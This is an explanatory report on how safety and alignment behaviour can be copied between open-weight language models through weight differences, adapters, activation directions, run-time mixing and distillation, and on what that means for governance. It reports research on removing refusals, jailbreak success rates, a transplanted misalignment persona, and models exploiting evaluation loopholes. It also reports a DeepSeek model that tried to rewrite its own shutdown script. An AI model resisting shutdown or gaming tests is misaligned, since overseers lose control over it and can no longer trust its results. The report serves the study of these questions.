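# How cheap transfer of alignment between open-weight AI models affects governance

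## Open-weight models and the training that sets their behaviour

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The companies that make these models also pay to train them to behave in chosen ways, such as refusing to help with a weapon or admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. The downloadable files contain this behaviour along with the model's other abilities. Other people can then transfer the behaviour, which means putting it into another model without repeating the original work.

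The newsletter Interconnects estimated that turning the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, into an assistant cost more than $50 million and took about 200 people. This is a guess based mainly on headcount and data costs. The same method gave $10–20 million for Llama 2 a year earlier and far less than $1 million for the first LLaMA. Meta released both the raw Llama 3.1 and the finished assistant, so anyone can download the two, subtract the raw model's parameters from the assistant's, and add the difference to a third model of the same shape. This involves no training, and for the smallest Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, it can be done in an afternoon.

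Only experiments can show whether the behaviour transfers intact, but the possibility changes who can shape how AI models behave. Meta is the upstream developer here, the organisation that trains and releases the original model. The person who downloaded the files is a downstream modifier, meaning anyone who changes a released model and uses it or passes it on. If modifiers can reuse expensive work at almost no cost, how much control does the upstream developer still have, and why would it keep paying for that work?

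### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during pretraining. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Pretraining runs the model on a large body of text and adjusts the weights step by step to make the token that actually came next more probable. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts the usual amount of pretraining text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. One trillion tokens of text take up three to five terabytes, and laboratories collect and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they use.

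Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and sets its behaviour. Developers typically train the model on examples of instructions with good answers, then on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also include examples of what to refuse, and how, in these stages.

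Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that for MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi kept the base models of the previous version and spent far more on reinforcement learning.

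Pretraining also affects a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that descriptions of AI in the pretraining text affect how the assistant later behaves, and proposes mixing in synthetic text to steer it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that safety post-training uses a small dataset and a limited budget compared with pretraining, and often changes the weights only modestly. It therefore suggests that the model may learn safe conduct on the surface without building it into its deeper representations. A modest change is convenient to copy to another model, but it may also be easy to lose.

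### Weights, activations and the tools for changing them

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a piece of text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, activations change with the text. The activations at one layer are a point in a space of many dimensions, often thousands. A direction is a vector in that space that changes a behaviour when added to the activations or removed from them, for example by making refusals more or less frequent.

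Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset than the one used for pretraining. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the weight difference is

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

and a modifier can add Δ to the weights of any other model with the same arrangement of layers and the same dimensions. The sum always exists. It need not be a good model.

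An adapter does a similar job with fewer numbers. It is a small set of added parameters that changes a model while its original weights stay fixed, and the usual way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers in all. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows:

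W′ = W + BA

B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W. Training changes only B and A, and people can share them in a file separate from the model.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When those outputs are ordinary text, the student's maker doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and design. Meta distilled its small open model Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse Spark, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

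A model's ancestry matters because a modifier can only add a weight difference to a model of matching shape. A lineage is a group of models descended from the same base model or the same pretraining run. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises an autumn survey by Hugging Face, the main site for hosting open models, which found that developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Lineages also cross borders. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, draws on Hugging Face's summer survey to report that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones.

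Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. The new model does not join the other's lineage, but it may still pick up some of its traits. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training recipes have long relied on DeepSeek's.

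### Behaviour that testers can see, and values that they cannot

Alignment behaviour is what developers have trained a model to do or avoid, such as refusing dangerous requests, being honest or keeping a stable character. Testers can observe all of this, for example by sending a model a thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals. Anyone else with the same weights can repeat the test.

Models with different values or intentions can behave the same way on a test. One model might refuse a request because training has given it something like a general aversion to causing harm, another because certain words trigger a refusal. Both get the same score on a test full of those words, and they behave differently only when a request comes in an unfamiliar form. Bengio and colleagues also noted that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and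 to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good test result may not hold in deployment.

This limits what an experiment on transfer can establish. If a student model refuses as often as its teacher, a behaviour has transferred, at least under test conditions, but it remains unclear whether anything that could properly be called a value transferred too.

### Open weights and hosted services

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has helped build open-weight models, contrasts them with models like Claude and GPT, which their makers offer only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the maker's own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally offer their most advanced models only this way and retain "tight control of the weights and infrastructure" (Fortune, August 2026).

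The developer of a hosted model can log requests and check them for misuse, suspend accounts, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. If a fault turns up, the developer can replace or withdraw the model for every user at once. The developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies. It cannot see what people type into copies on their own machines. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and deleting the original from Hugging Face does not remove existing copies. This independence from the developer also attracts users, who can keep confidential data on their own servers, adapt the model to a task and rely on it not to change or disappear.

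DeepSeek distributes models both ways, and a recent test shows how the two can differ. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Part of what a user of a hosted service experiences as the model's good behaviour is the work of filters around it, and those stay behind on the server. (DeepSeek now requires separate approval for each channel.)

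Meta has dealt with this by building more of the safeguards into the weights. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, which Fortune (2026) described at the time as primarily an in-house tool. In October it released a downloadable version, Muse Spark Open. The documentation, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, mentions additional safety post-training to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without surrounding guardrails, though Meta still recommends adding some. Because these safeguards are in the weights, people who modify the model also have access to them, whether to copy or remove them.

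After a release, the developer's remaining control over the model is mostly contractual. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow nearly any use. Others forbid certain uses or require companies above a given revenue to sign a separate agreement. Lambert says much of this licensing has never been tested in court, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### The field in late 2026

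Meta started the current run of open-weight releases with LLaMA in February 2023, and for two years its models were the usual starting point for other developers. The French company Mistral followed in September 2023. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, drew worldwide attention to Chinese laboratories in January 2025, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, that August. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder reported.

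The table lists the main recent releases. Most of the largest are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion of its 816 billion. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

| Maker | Release in 2026 | Parameters | Terms | Source |
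|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, July | 2.8 trillion | Custom licence with a revenue threshold | 闫; Lambert |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-5.3, August | – | Custom licence; security review for the largest companies | Lambert |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-27B, August | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 for the Qwen family | 凤凰网; Lambert |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, October | – | MIT for the MiMo family | Brand and Lambert; Lambert |
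| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash-1017, October | 552 billion | MIT | Brand and Lambert |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open, October | 816 billion | Custom licence with a revenue threshold and a use policy | Lambert |
| Reflection (US) | Beam 1.0, October | 501 billion | Apache 2.0 | Brand and Lambert |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3.5 Super, October | 120 billion | Most of the training data released too | Brand and Lambert |

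Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

Chinese companies clearly lead in open-weight models, in both performance and usage. Lambert estimated in October that, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open ranks somewhere above GLM-5.2 and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Lambert counts this as real progress, because the best American open models had been largely irrelevant to customers who need top performance. The best open models of any country trail the best closed models by some months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter,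 a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

But OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it, and downloads give a different picture of what people run. 华尔街见闻 reported that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for about 1%. The models that make the news are a small part of those that people modify.

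Models described as "open" differ in how much their developers release. An open-weight model comes with its finished parameters. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how it acquired its behaviour and try to reproduce it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that published the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Fully open models come largely from research groups and non-profits, including EleutherAI (Pythia), the Allen Institute (OLMo) and the Marin project. Nvidia publishes most but not all of its data. When developers publish their training materials, anyone who wants to reuse a model's behaviour has what produced it as well as the finished model. The Allen Institute released these materials for Tülu 3, a post-training project from November 2024.

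### Three routes for transfer

The weights route adds a weight difference or an adapter to a model of compatible shape. *SafeGene* (2026), for example, extracts a reusable safety adapter from the difference between a well-behaved model and a deliberately weakened copy of it. The internal-directions route finds a vector that governs a behaviour in one model's activations and maps it into those of another. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) attempts this with image generators, fitting the map on harmless prompts alone. The data route trains the second model on material that the first produced or helped to make. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), for example, takes a safety dataset built with a Llama 2 model and reuses it on two later Llama models and one from Mistral, because building the dataset is the slowest part of the procedure.

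## Copying behaviour through weights and internal directions

### Weight differences

A modifier who adds a weight difference to a new model is assuming that post-training would have moved the new model's weights in much the same way as it moved the old one's. Let Δₛ be the weight difference from a source model, θₜ the weights of the target base model, and θₜ′ the weights that fine-tuning would have given the target. The assumption is then

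θₜ′ ≈ θₜ + Δₛ

This is a guess about how neural networks respond to training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested it on several open models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. In their main experiment, they subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama 3.0 8B from those of Meta's assistant version and added the difference to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without any training. The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, rose from 36.4 to 83.3, compared with 80.5 for Meta's official Llama 3.1 assistant.

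The other results were less favorable. In the table, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 official assistant | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
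| Llama 3.0 official assistant | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

On MATH, the combined model scores 20 points below the official Llama 3.1 assistant but within about a point of the Llama 3.0 assistant, the source of the added difference. GSM8K and MMLU show the same pattern. The combined model has gained the effects of the older post-training, including its weaknesses. Lin and colleagues also did the reverse, adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3.0 base. That model scored 44.7 on MATH, compared with 28.8 for Meta's own post-trained version of the same base. People who keep an older base model, perhaps because they have adapted it to their needs, can therefore still get much of the benefit of its developer's later post-training.

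People who modify models can reuse their own work in the same way. The team fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 assistant on Turkish and added the resulting change in weights to the Llama 3.1 assistant. This raised the Llama 3.1 assistant's score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 27.7 to 43.2, the same score as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 assistant. The method did not improve performance in Sinhala, because the Llama 3.1 assistant was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 assistant.

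A second experiment showed the limits of this transfer. The Allen Institute has published snapshots of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from different points in pretraining. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each of five snapshots on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each weight difference to the other four. The last snapshot scores 65.5 on GSM8K by itself and 75.5 when fine-tuned directly. With the difference from its nearest neighbour, taken 6,000 training steps earlier, it scores 77.1. With the difference from the earliest snapshot, it scores 19.6, losing most of its ability to do arithmetic, even though all five snapshots have the same shape, come from the same pretraining run and were fine-tuned on the same data.

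The explanation that Lin and colleagues favour is linear connectivity. Two sets of weights θₐ and θ_b are linearly connected if every mixture

(1 − x)θₐ + xθ_b, with x between 0 and 1,

performs about as well as the two ends. Two good models often fail this test, because a straight line between them passes through weights that make a bad model. Where it holds, the two models lie in one region of good solutions, and a step that improves one of them is likely to improve the other. The target must also be capable enough to use what it receives. The earliest snapshot went from 13.2 to only 19.0 with its neighbour's difference, while direct fine-tuning took it to 45.1.

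These benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, but not safety. A model can follow instructions very well without refusing any requests. Meta's post-training included refusals, so the Llama difference presumably contains them too, but a high IFEval score is not evidence that they transferred.

### Safety adapters, patches and translators

Research on moving safety through weights has mostly dealt with the narrower problem of restoring safety lost in fine-tuning. A company fine-tunes a well-behaved model on its own data, the model gets better at the job but worse at refusing harmful requests, and the company wants to restore the refusals without repeating the safety training.

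In *SafeGene*, a LoRA adapter goes into every layer of the weakened copy of a well-behaved model, and training changes only the adapter until the copy reproduces the good model's answers to harmful requests, with a penalty for getting worse on harmless ones. The next step compares how strongly each layer responds to harmful and to harmless text, and keeps the adapter only in the layers with the greatest contrast. Finally the developer attaches these parts to a model that someone has fine-tuned for a task. In each chosen layer the weights become

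W′ = W + αBA

where B and A stay frozen. The developer adjusts only α, one number per layer, using a few safety examples from the new model's domain.

The tests covered five models, each fine-tuned on four ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, by an average of 7.7 points. The adapter then lowered it by 11.5 points, so the repaired models were on average slightly safer than the originals, and accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. The gains were uneven, with the rate falling by 26 points for one small Qwen model and by 3 to 8 points for Llama-3-8B. Safety was still modest after the repair. After training on news stories, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 51% of the requests in one benchmark, and to 34% with the adapter.

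*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for models that become harmful when a company fine-tunes them for customers on the company's servers. Usually, the company trains a deliberately harmful version of its model, subtracts its weights from those of the good version, and adds the difference to the customer's model. If it adds too little, the harm remains, and if it adds too much, the model gets worse at the customer's task. TRACE instead trains a patch on many damaged versions of the model. It first simulates a customer's fine-tuning by updating the whole model on a batch each of harmful and ordinary examples. Then it freezes the model and updates a LoRA patch so that the patched model refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks. Repeating these two steps exposes the patch to increasingly corrupted versions of the model. The company trains one patch per base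 model and adds it to every customer's version, which takes about half a second.

The results are much stronger than SafeGene's. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 harmful examples, only 11% of its answers to separate harmful requests were safe. The patch raised this to 100%, while the best rival method reached 23%. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the patched models gave safe answers 94 to 100% of the time, and their accuracy at summarising, database queries and mathematics changed by at most 1.7 points. When the customer's data mixed harmful and ordinary examples, the existing method SafeDelta did about as well. Few summarising or database tasks resemble a dangerous request, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the patched models have become overcautious. Li and colleagues assume that the company keeps both the weights and the patch private.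 They apply the patch after the harmful fine-tuning, whereas someone who has downloaded a patched model can do harmful fine-tuning after the patch.

Another approach repairs adapters that people download from strangers. A medical adapter trained without safety examples contains no refusals, and the person who downloads it usually has neither the medical data nor a safety dataset to retrain it with. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, built a neural network that takes an adapter's weights and outputs safer ones. They trained it on pairs of adapters from the same professional field, one made with field data alone and one with safety examples mixed in. Such a network needs inputs of fixed size, so the system has a separate translator for each shape of weight matrix. It also blends a cautious translator with an aggressive one, matrix by matrix. The aggressive one can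 make almost any adapter safe, but it does this by turning them all into nearly the same adapter, which erases the expertise people downloaded them for.

The translated adapters cut the attack success rate from 70% to 13% and kept 88% of the professional knowledge, in tests across eight fields and four model families with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adapters trained with safety examples from the start had a much lower attack success rate, 1.4%. The method also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public site. Each base model needs its own set of translators, and Arazzi and colleagues make no claim about publishers who design an adapter to defeat the translation.

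Arazzi and colleagues found that the change in weights that makes a medical adapter safe points in an almost unrelated direction to the change that makes a legal adapter safe. They conclude that no single fixed correction can repair every adapter, which seems to contradict the success of TRACE's single patch. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the apparent conflict. TRACE repairs descendants of a model that once refused harmful requests, so it may only have to restore refusals that fine-tuning has suppressed. Arazzi and colleagues worked with base models that had never learned to refuse, so each correction had to create refusals from scratch.

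### Directions within one model

The usual way to find a direction in a model's activations is to subtract one average from another. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at one layer, and computes

v = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The difference-in-means vector v summarises how the model's activations change when a request is harmful. Adding a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes tends to make it refuse more often.

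In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) made that addition permanent with a small change to the weights. Fifty pairs of harmful and harmless requests were enough to find the vector for each model. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) fell from 91% to 37%. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The side effects were larger in smaller models. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

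The same vector can also be used to remove refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues built on a 2024 discovery by Arditi and colleagues that suppressing a single direction disables refusals in many open chat models. The permanent change restored refusals in Dolphin, one of the openly available series of "uncensored" models, which their makers have trained to ignore safety. The Dolphin models evidently still contained a usable safety direction.

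### Mapping a direction into another family

All of this happens within one model. A vector from a Llama model has no meaning in a Qwen model, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions and will in any case use them differently. The vector needs a translation, and a linear map is the simplest kind. Run the same prompts through both models and put the activations in two tables, Xₛ for the source and Xₜ for the target, with one row per prompt. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, finds the matrix M that minimises

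‖XₛM − Xₜ‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term measures how badly the map predicts the target's activations, and the second keeps the numbers in M small. The translated direction is vₜ = vₛM. Fitting M requires no examples of the behaviour the direction controls.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* that such maps carry directions between language models, that a map also works for concepts other than those used to fit it, and that directions from small models can control larger ones. If this held for safety in general, a laboratory could find a direction once, in a cheap model, and use it in any other model. However, adding a large vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to what the vector represents.

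Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested for this in four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, each with one to three billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned them on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, which can produce emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting how many of 115 responses contained code or related material that did not belong there. Each model produced 4 such responses before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards. Unwanted code is a rather indirect sign of misalignment, which more often means deceptive or dangerous advice.

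The direction was the mean activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original. Subtracting it from the same model's activations removed between 21 and 51 of the unwanted responses. Syed then repeated the experiment with random vectors of equal length, with vectors at right angles to the real one, and with vectors from the wrong layer. In three of the four models these did almost nothing, so the direction itself was responsible. (Gemma's result depended on which random vector it received.)

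When directions were mapped from one family to another, six of the twelve possible pairs showed a clear reduction, but Syed describes random vectors as performing comparably. The reductions ranged from 13 responses for Ministral's direction in Llama to 46 for Qwen's direction in Llama, and in all six pairs a random vector achieved at least half the reduction. The mapped vectors were disturbing the target model in a way that happened to suppress the code. A developer who relied on them might see the bad behaviour fall without knowing what else had changed.

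Oddly, random vectors had no effect in the first experiment but a large one in the second, possibly because they were longer in the second. Syed matched each random vector's length to that of the vector it replaced, so if mapping produced longer vectors, the random ones would have been longer too. The map may also have been poor. Syed fitted it on 115 prompts, but the models' activations have more than a thousand dimensions, so many different maps would have fitted equally well.

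Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, got a more encouraging result with a different kind of translation. They chose 300 varied prompts as anchors and described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on those prompts. Every direction then becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's size. They averaged the lists for the same behaviour across several source models and converted the average back into a vector for a model that was not one of the sources.

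Kim and Han compared five model families in this way. Directions for the same behaviour were very similar across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, with an average cosine of 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Gemma's directions averaged only 0.19 with the other four. They chose the layer in each model where the families agreed best, so the 0.79 is somewhat higher than an arbitrary layer would give.

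Adding the translated refusal direction to Mistral changed its refusal rate by 0.22 on one benchmark and by 0.43 and 0.46 on two others, while adding a random vector had little effect. These figures measure the difference between pushing the model hard against refusal and pushing it hard towards refusal, so they overstate how much safer an ordinary Mistral model would become. Still, the translated direction had a larger effect than a random vector, a test that Syed's mapped directions failed.

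The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Kim and Han used larger models, averaged over several sources and transferred refusal, while Syed transferred the trace of a brief fine-tuning run. Developers deliberately train refusal into nearly every assistant, often on similar data, so it seems more likely than a side effect of fine-tuning to have a common form inside different models. The studies agree that Gemma is a poor recipient, and none of Syed's directions had any effect on it.

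*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* reports a third test, on image generators, again with a random vector for comparison. The source direction came from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version, and the map came from 27,000 harmless texts. The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors marked as unsafe. The second column shows results for a direction found in the generator itself, and the third for one mapped from Llama 3.1 by ridge regression.

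| Image generator | Unmodified | Own direction | Mapped from Llama | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.286 | 0.096 | 0.124 | 0.299 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.384 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.222 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.171 |

The evidence is good for the two Flux models, where the mapped direction did nearly as well as the generator's own and a random vector did almost nothing. For Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the random vector accounted for at least two thirds of the improvement. It also damaged the pictures more than the mapped direction did, so some images were probably counted as safe only because their quality was poor. A different kind of map, which only rotates the source space, cut Z-Image-Turbo's unsafe images to 0.002 but severely reduced image quality.

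Transferring safety from a language model to an image generator is also a smaller step than it sounds, because the vector acts on the part of the generator that processes the prompt. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, that part is itself a Qwen language model, so it is a little surprising that the Flux models gave cleaner results.

### A transplanted persona

The same methods can transfer bad behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and collected the misaligned answers it then gave to questions unrelated to code. They subtracted the model's mean activation on its aligned answers from its mean activation on the misaligned ones. Researchers call the result a persona direction because it appears to control a general character and affects answers on many subjects.

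They then added the direction to a model that had never gone through the harmful fine-tuning and shared only its pretraining with the source. In one case they moved the vector from a fine-tuned assistant to the base model, and in another from a fine-tuned base model to an assistant trained on secure code. They didn't need to map the vector from one model to the other, because models with the same pretraining largely share the same internal coordinates. On average, 2.83% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random vectors of the same length.

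The effect is small but fairly robust, with about 28 misaligned answers per thousand compared with 11 for a random vector. It appeared with directions from three separate fine-tuning runs (a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction), and a sentiment vector did not reproduce it. On twenty questions that were not used to find the direction, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the direction and 3.4% with a random vector. The source models, which were assistant models that Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA, gave misaligned answers only 3.4% of the time, so the vector transferred much of their weak misalignment.

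The experiment therefore supports the claim that something in the pretrained model corresponds to a misaligned character, and that amplifying it causes misaligned answers without any harmful training. But more than 97% of the answers were unaffected, so the experiment doesn't support the fear that a malicious character can be transferred from one model to another.

Even among closely related models, the effect depended on the recipient. When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B assistant, 0 of 800 answers were misaligned. A second persona vector, which they built inside that assistant without any insecure-code training, raised the rate to 11.5% at the same strength, so the assistant can be affected by such vectors. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but did not test, that the first vector contains components specific to the fine-tuned model it came from.

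Different harmful datasets also produce rather different directions. The directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.27 after a correction for the uneven shape of the activation space, and those from financial and sports advice overlapped even less with the others. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing the medical-advice direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the insecure-code direction had no effect. Steering a model away from the persona while it trained on the bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%. These results are evidence against any plan to screen or repair models with one universal vector for misalignment.

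### Mixing two models at run time

The last method leaves both models unchanged and combines their probabilities for the next token. A well-behaved model asked for something dangerous will give high probability to words that begin a refusal. Blending these probabilities with a second model's may make that model refuse as well.

Earlier versions of this idea needed two models with the same vocabulary of tokens, which usually meant the same family. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, removed that requirement by going through text. At each step the well-behaved model, or anchor, provides its fifty likeliest tokens. The system turns each into ordinary text and looks up that text in the other model's vocabulary. Where the two match, the new score for a token w is

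α · p_anchor(w) + (1 − α) · p_target(w)

with α normally set to one half. In models from different families about 12% of the anchor's tokens have no single counterpart, and the standard version drops them. The system writes the first six tokens this way, in three alternative versions. The target model then finishes all three answers alone, and a small language model acting as judge picks the safest.

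The anchor throughout was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The targets were three specialist models, for medicine, finance and mathematics, and two base models, one of which shared the anchor's vocabulary. The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench, another such set. But on WildJailbreak, which contains more elaborate jailbreaks, the average gain was only 1.5 points, and the finance model refused less often than before.

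The method also made the target models refuse too much. Llama 3.1 8B refused 40% of the requests in XSTest, which the study uses to measure refusals of harmless questions, up from 5.6% before. Chawla and colleagues report that accuracy on the specialists' own tasks fell by only 0.4 points. That is informative for mathematics, but the medical model had little accuracy to lose because it had already scored below chance, at 13%, on a multiple-choice exam.

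To check how much of the gain came from the anchor's good behaviour, Chawla and colleagues also replaced the anchor with a version of the same model that had no safety training. Llama 3.1 8B still refused between 25 and 52% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark, and the safety-trained anchor added about 25 points. They estimate that the anchor's alignment accounts for roughly half the improvement and the search over several answers for the other half. An even simpler method, which starts every answer with a fixed opening and transfers nothing from any model, got more refusals on all four harmful benchmarks in the comparison and refused only slightly more harmless requests.

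A few words can have this effect because much of a model's safety training acts on the start of the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, mixing just the first three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench by 62 points. This fits the suspicion that safety training is often shallow, as does the behaviour of the mathematics model. After six mixed tokens, it would begin to refuse and then supply the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues had to mix twenty. The full method uses about five times as much computing as running the target alone, or twice as much with a single answer and no judge. It also protects only those who choose to use it, since anyone running the target model alone gets the original behaviour.

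### How closely related the models must be

The table ranks the methods from the closest relationship to the loosest, going by what experiments have shown to work.

| Method | Relationship between the models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter, patch or translator | Descendants of one base model | *SafeGene*; Li and colleagues; Arazzi and colleagues |
| Direction added without a map | The same pretraining | Drake and Eberstadt |
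| Weight difference | The same shape, and weights near enough to be linearly connected | Lin and colleagues |
| Direction added through a map | Any two models that can read the same prompts, though some families respond poorly | Kim and Han; Syed; *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* |
| Run-time mixing | None, as long as both models reveal their token probabilities | Chawla and colleagues |

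The middle of this order is debatable. Transfer between OLMo snapshots failed when they were too far apart, even though they came from a single pretraining run, so a weight difference can require a closer match between models than its place in the order suggests. Adapters and patches may also work between neighbouring versions of a model, as the Llama weight difference did, but the experiments here tested each one only on descendants of the model it was made for.

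Less of the original behaviour transfers when the two models are less closely related. Copying a weight difference between two versions of Llama transfers most of an assistant's post-training at once, including parts that the modifier may not want or know about. Mapping a direction from one model to another adjusts one tendency, and sometimes works for a different reason than the one assumed. Run-time mixing works between almost any two language models, but it mainly provides the opening words of a refusal, and only while someone keeps the second model running.

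## Copying behaviour through training data

Anyone who can train a language model can train it on text from any other model, because the model being trained (the student) splits the text into its own tokens. By contrast, transferring a weight difference requires a model of the same shape, and transferring a direction requires a map between the models that may not work. The effects of training also stay in the student's weights, unlike those of run-time mixing.

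A developer can copy behaviour by training a model on the outputs of a teacher model, which requires access to the teacher. They can also use a published dataset, a fixed file that anyone can download, such as the Llama 2 safety data that *Alignment-Weighted DPO* reused on later models. Or they can follow a published recipe for generating data, which can be used with different models and for different behaviour.

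### Whether distillation preserves safety

Distillation is often said to pass on a teacher's skill but not its safety. Much of the evidence comes from the R1 students, smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained in 2025 on reasoning written by R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models on five sets of harmful requests and ranked them by their worst result across several attacks. The R1 students were consistently less safe in this ranking than the models DeepSeek had started from. For a Llama assistant with 70 billion parameters, the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation, but two Qwen students resisted the same kind of prompt better than before.

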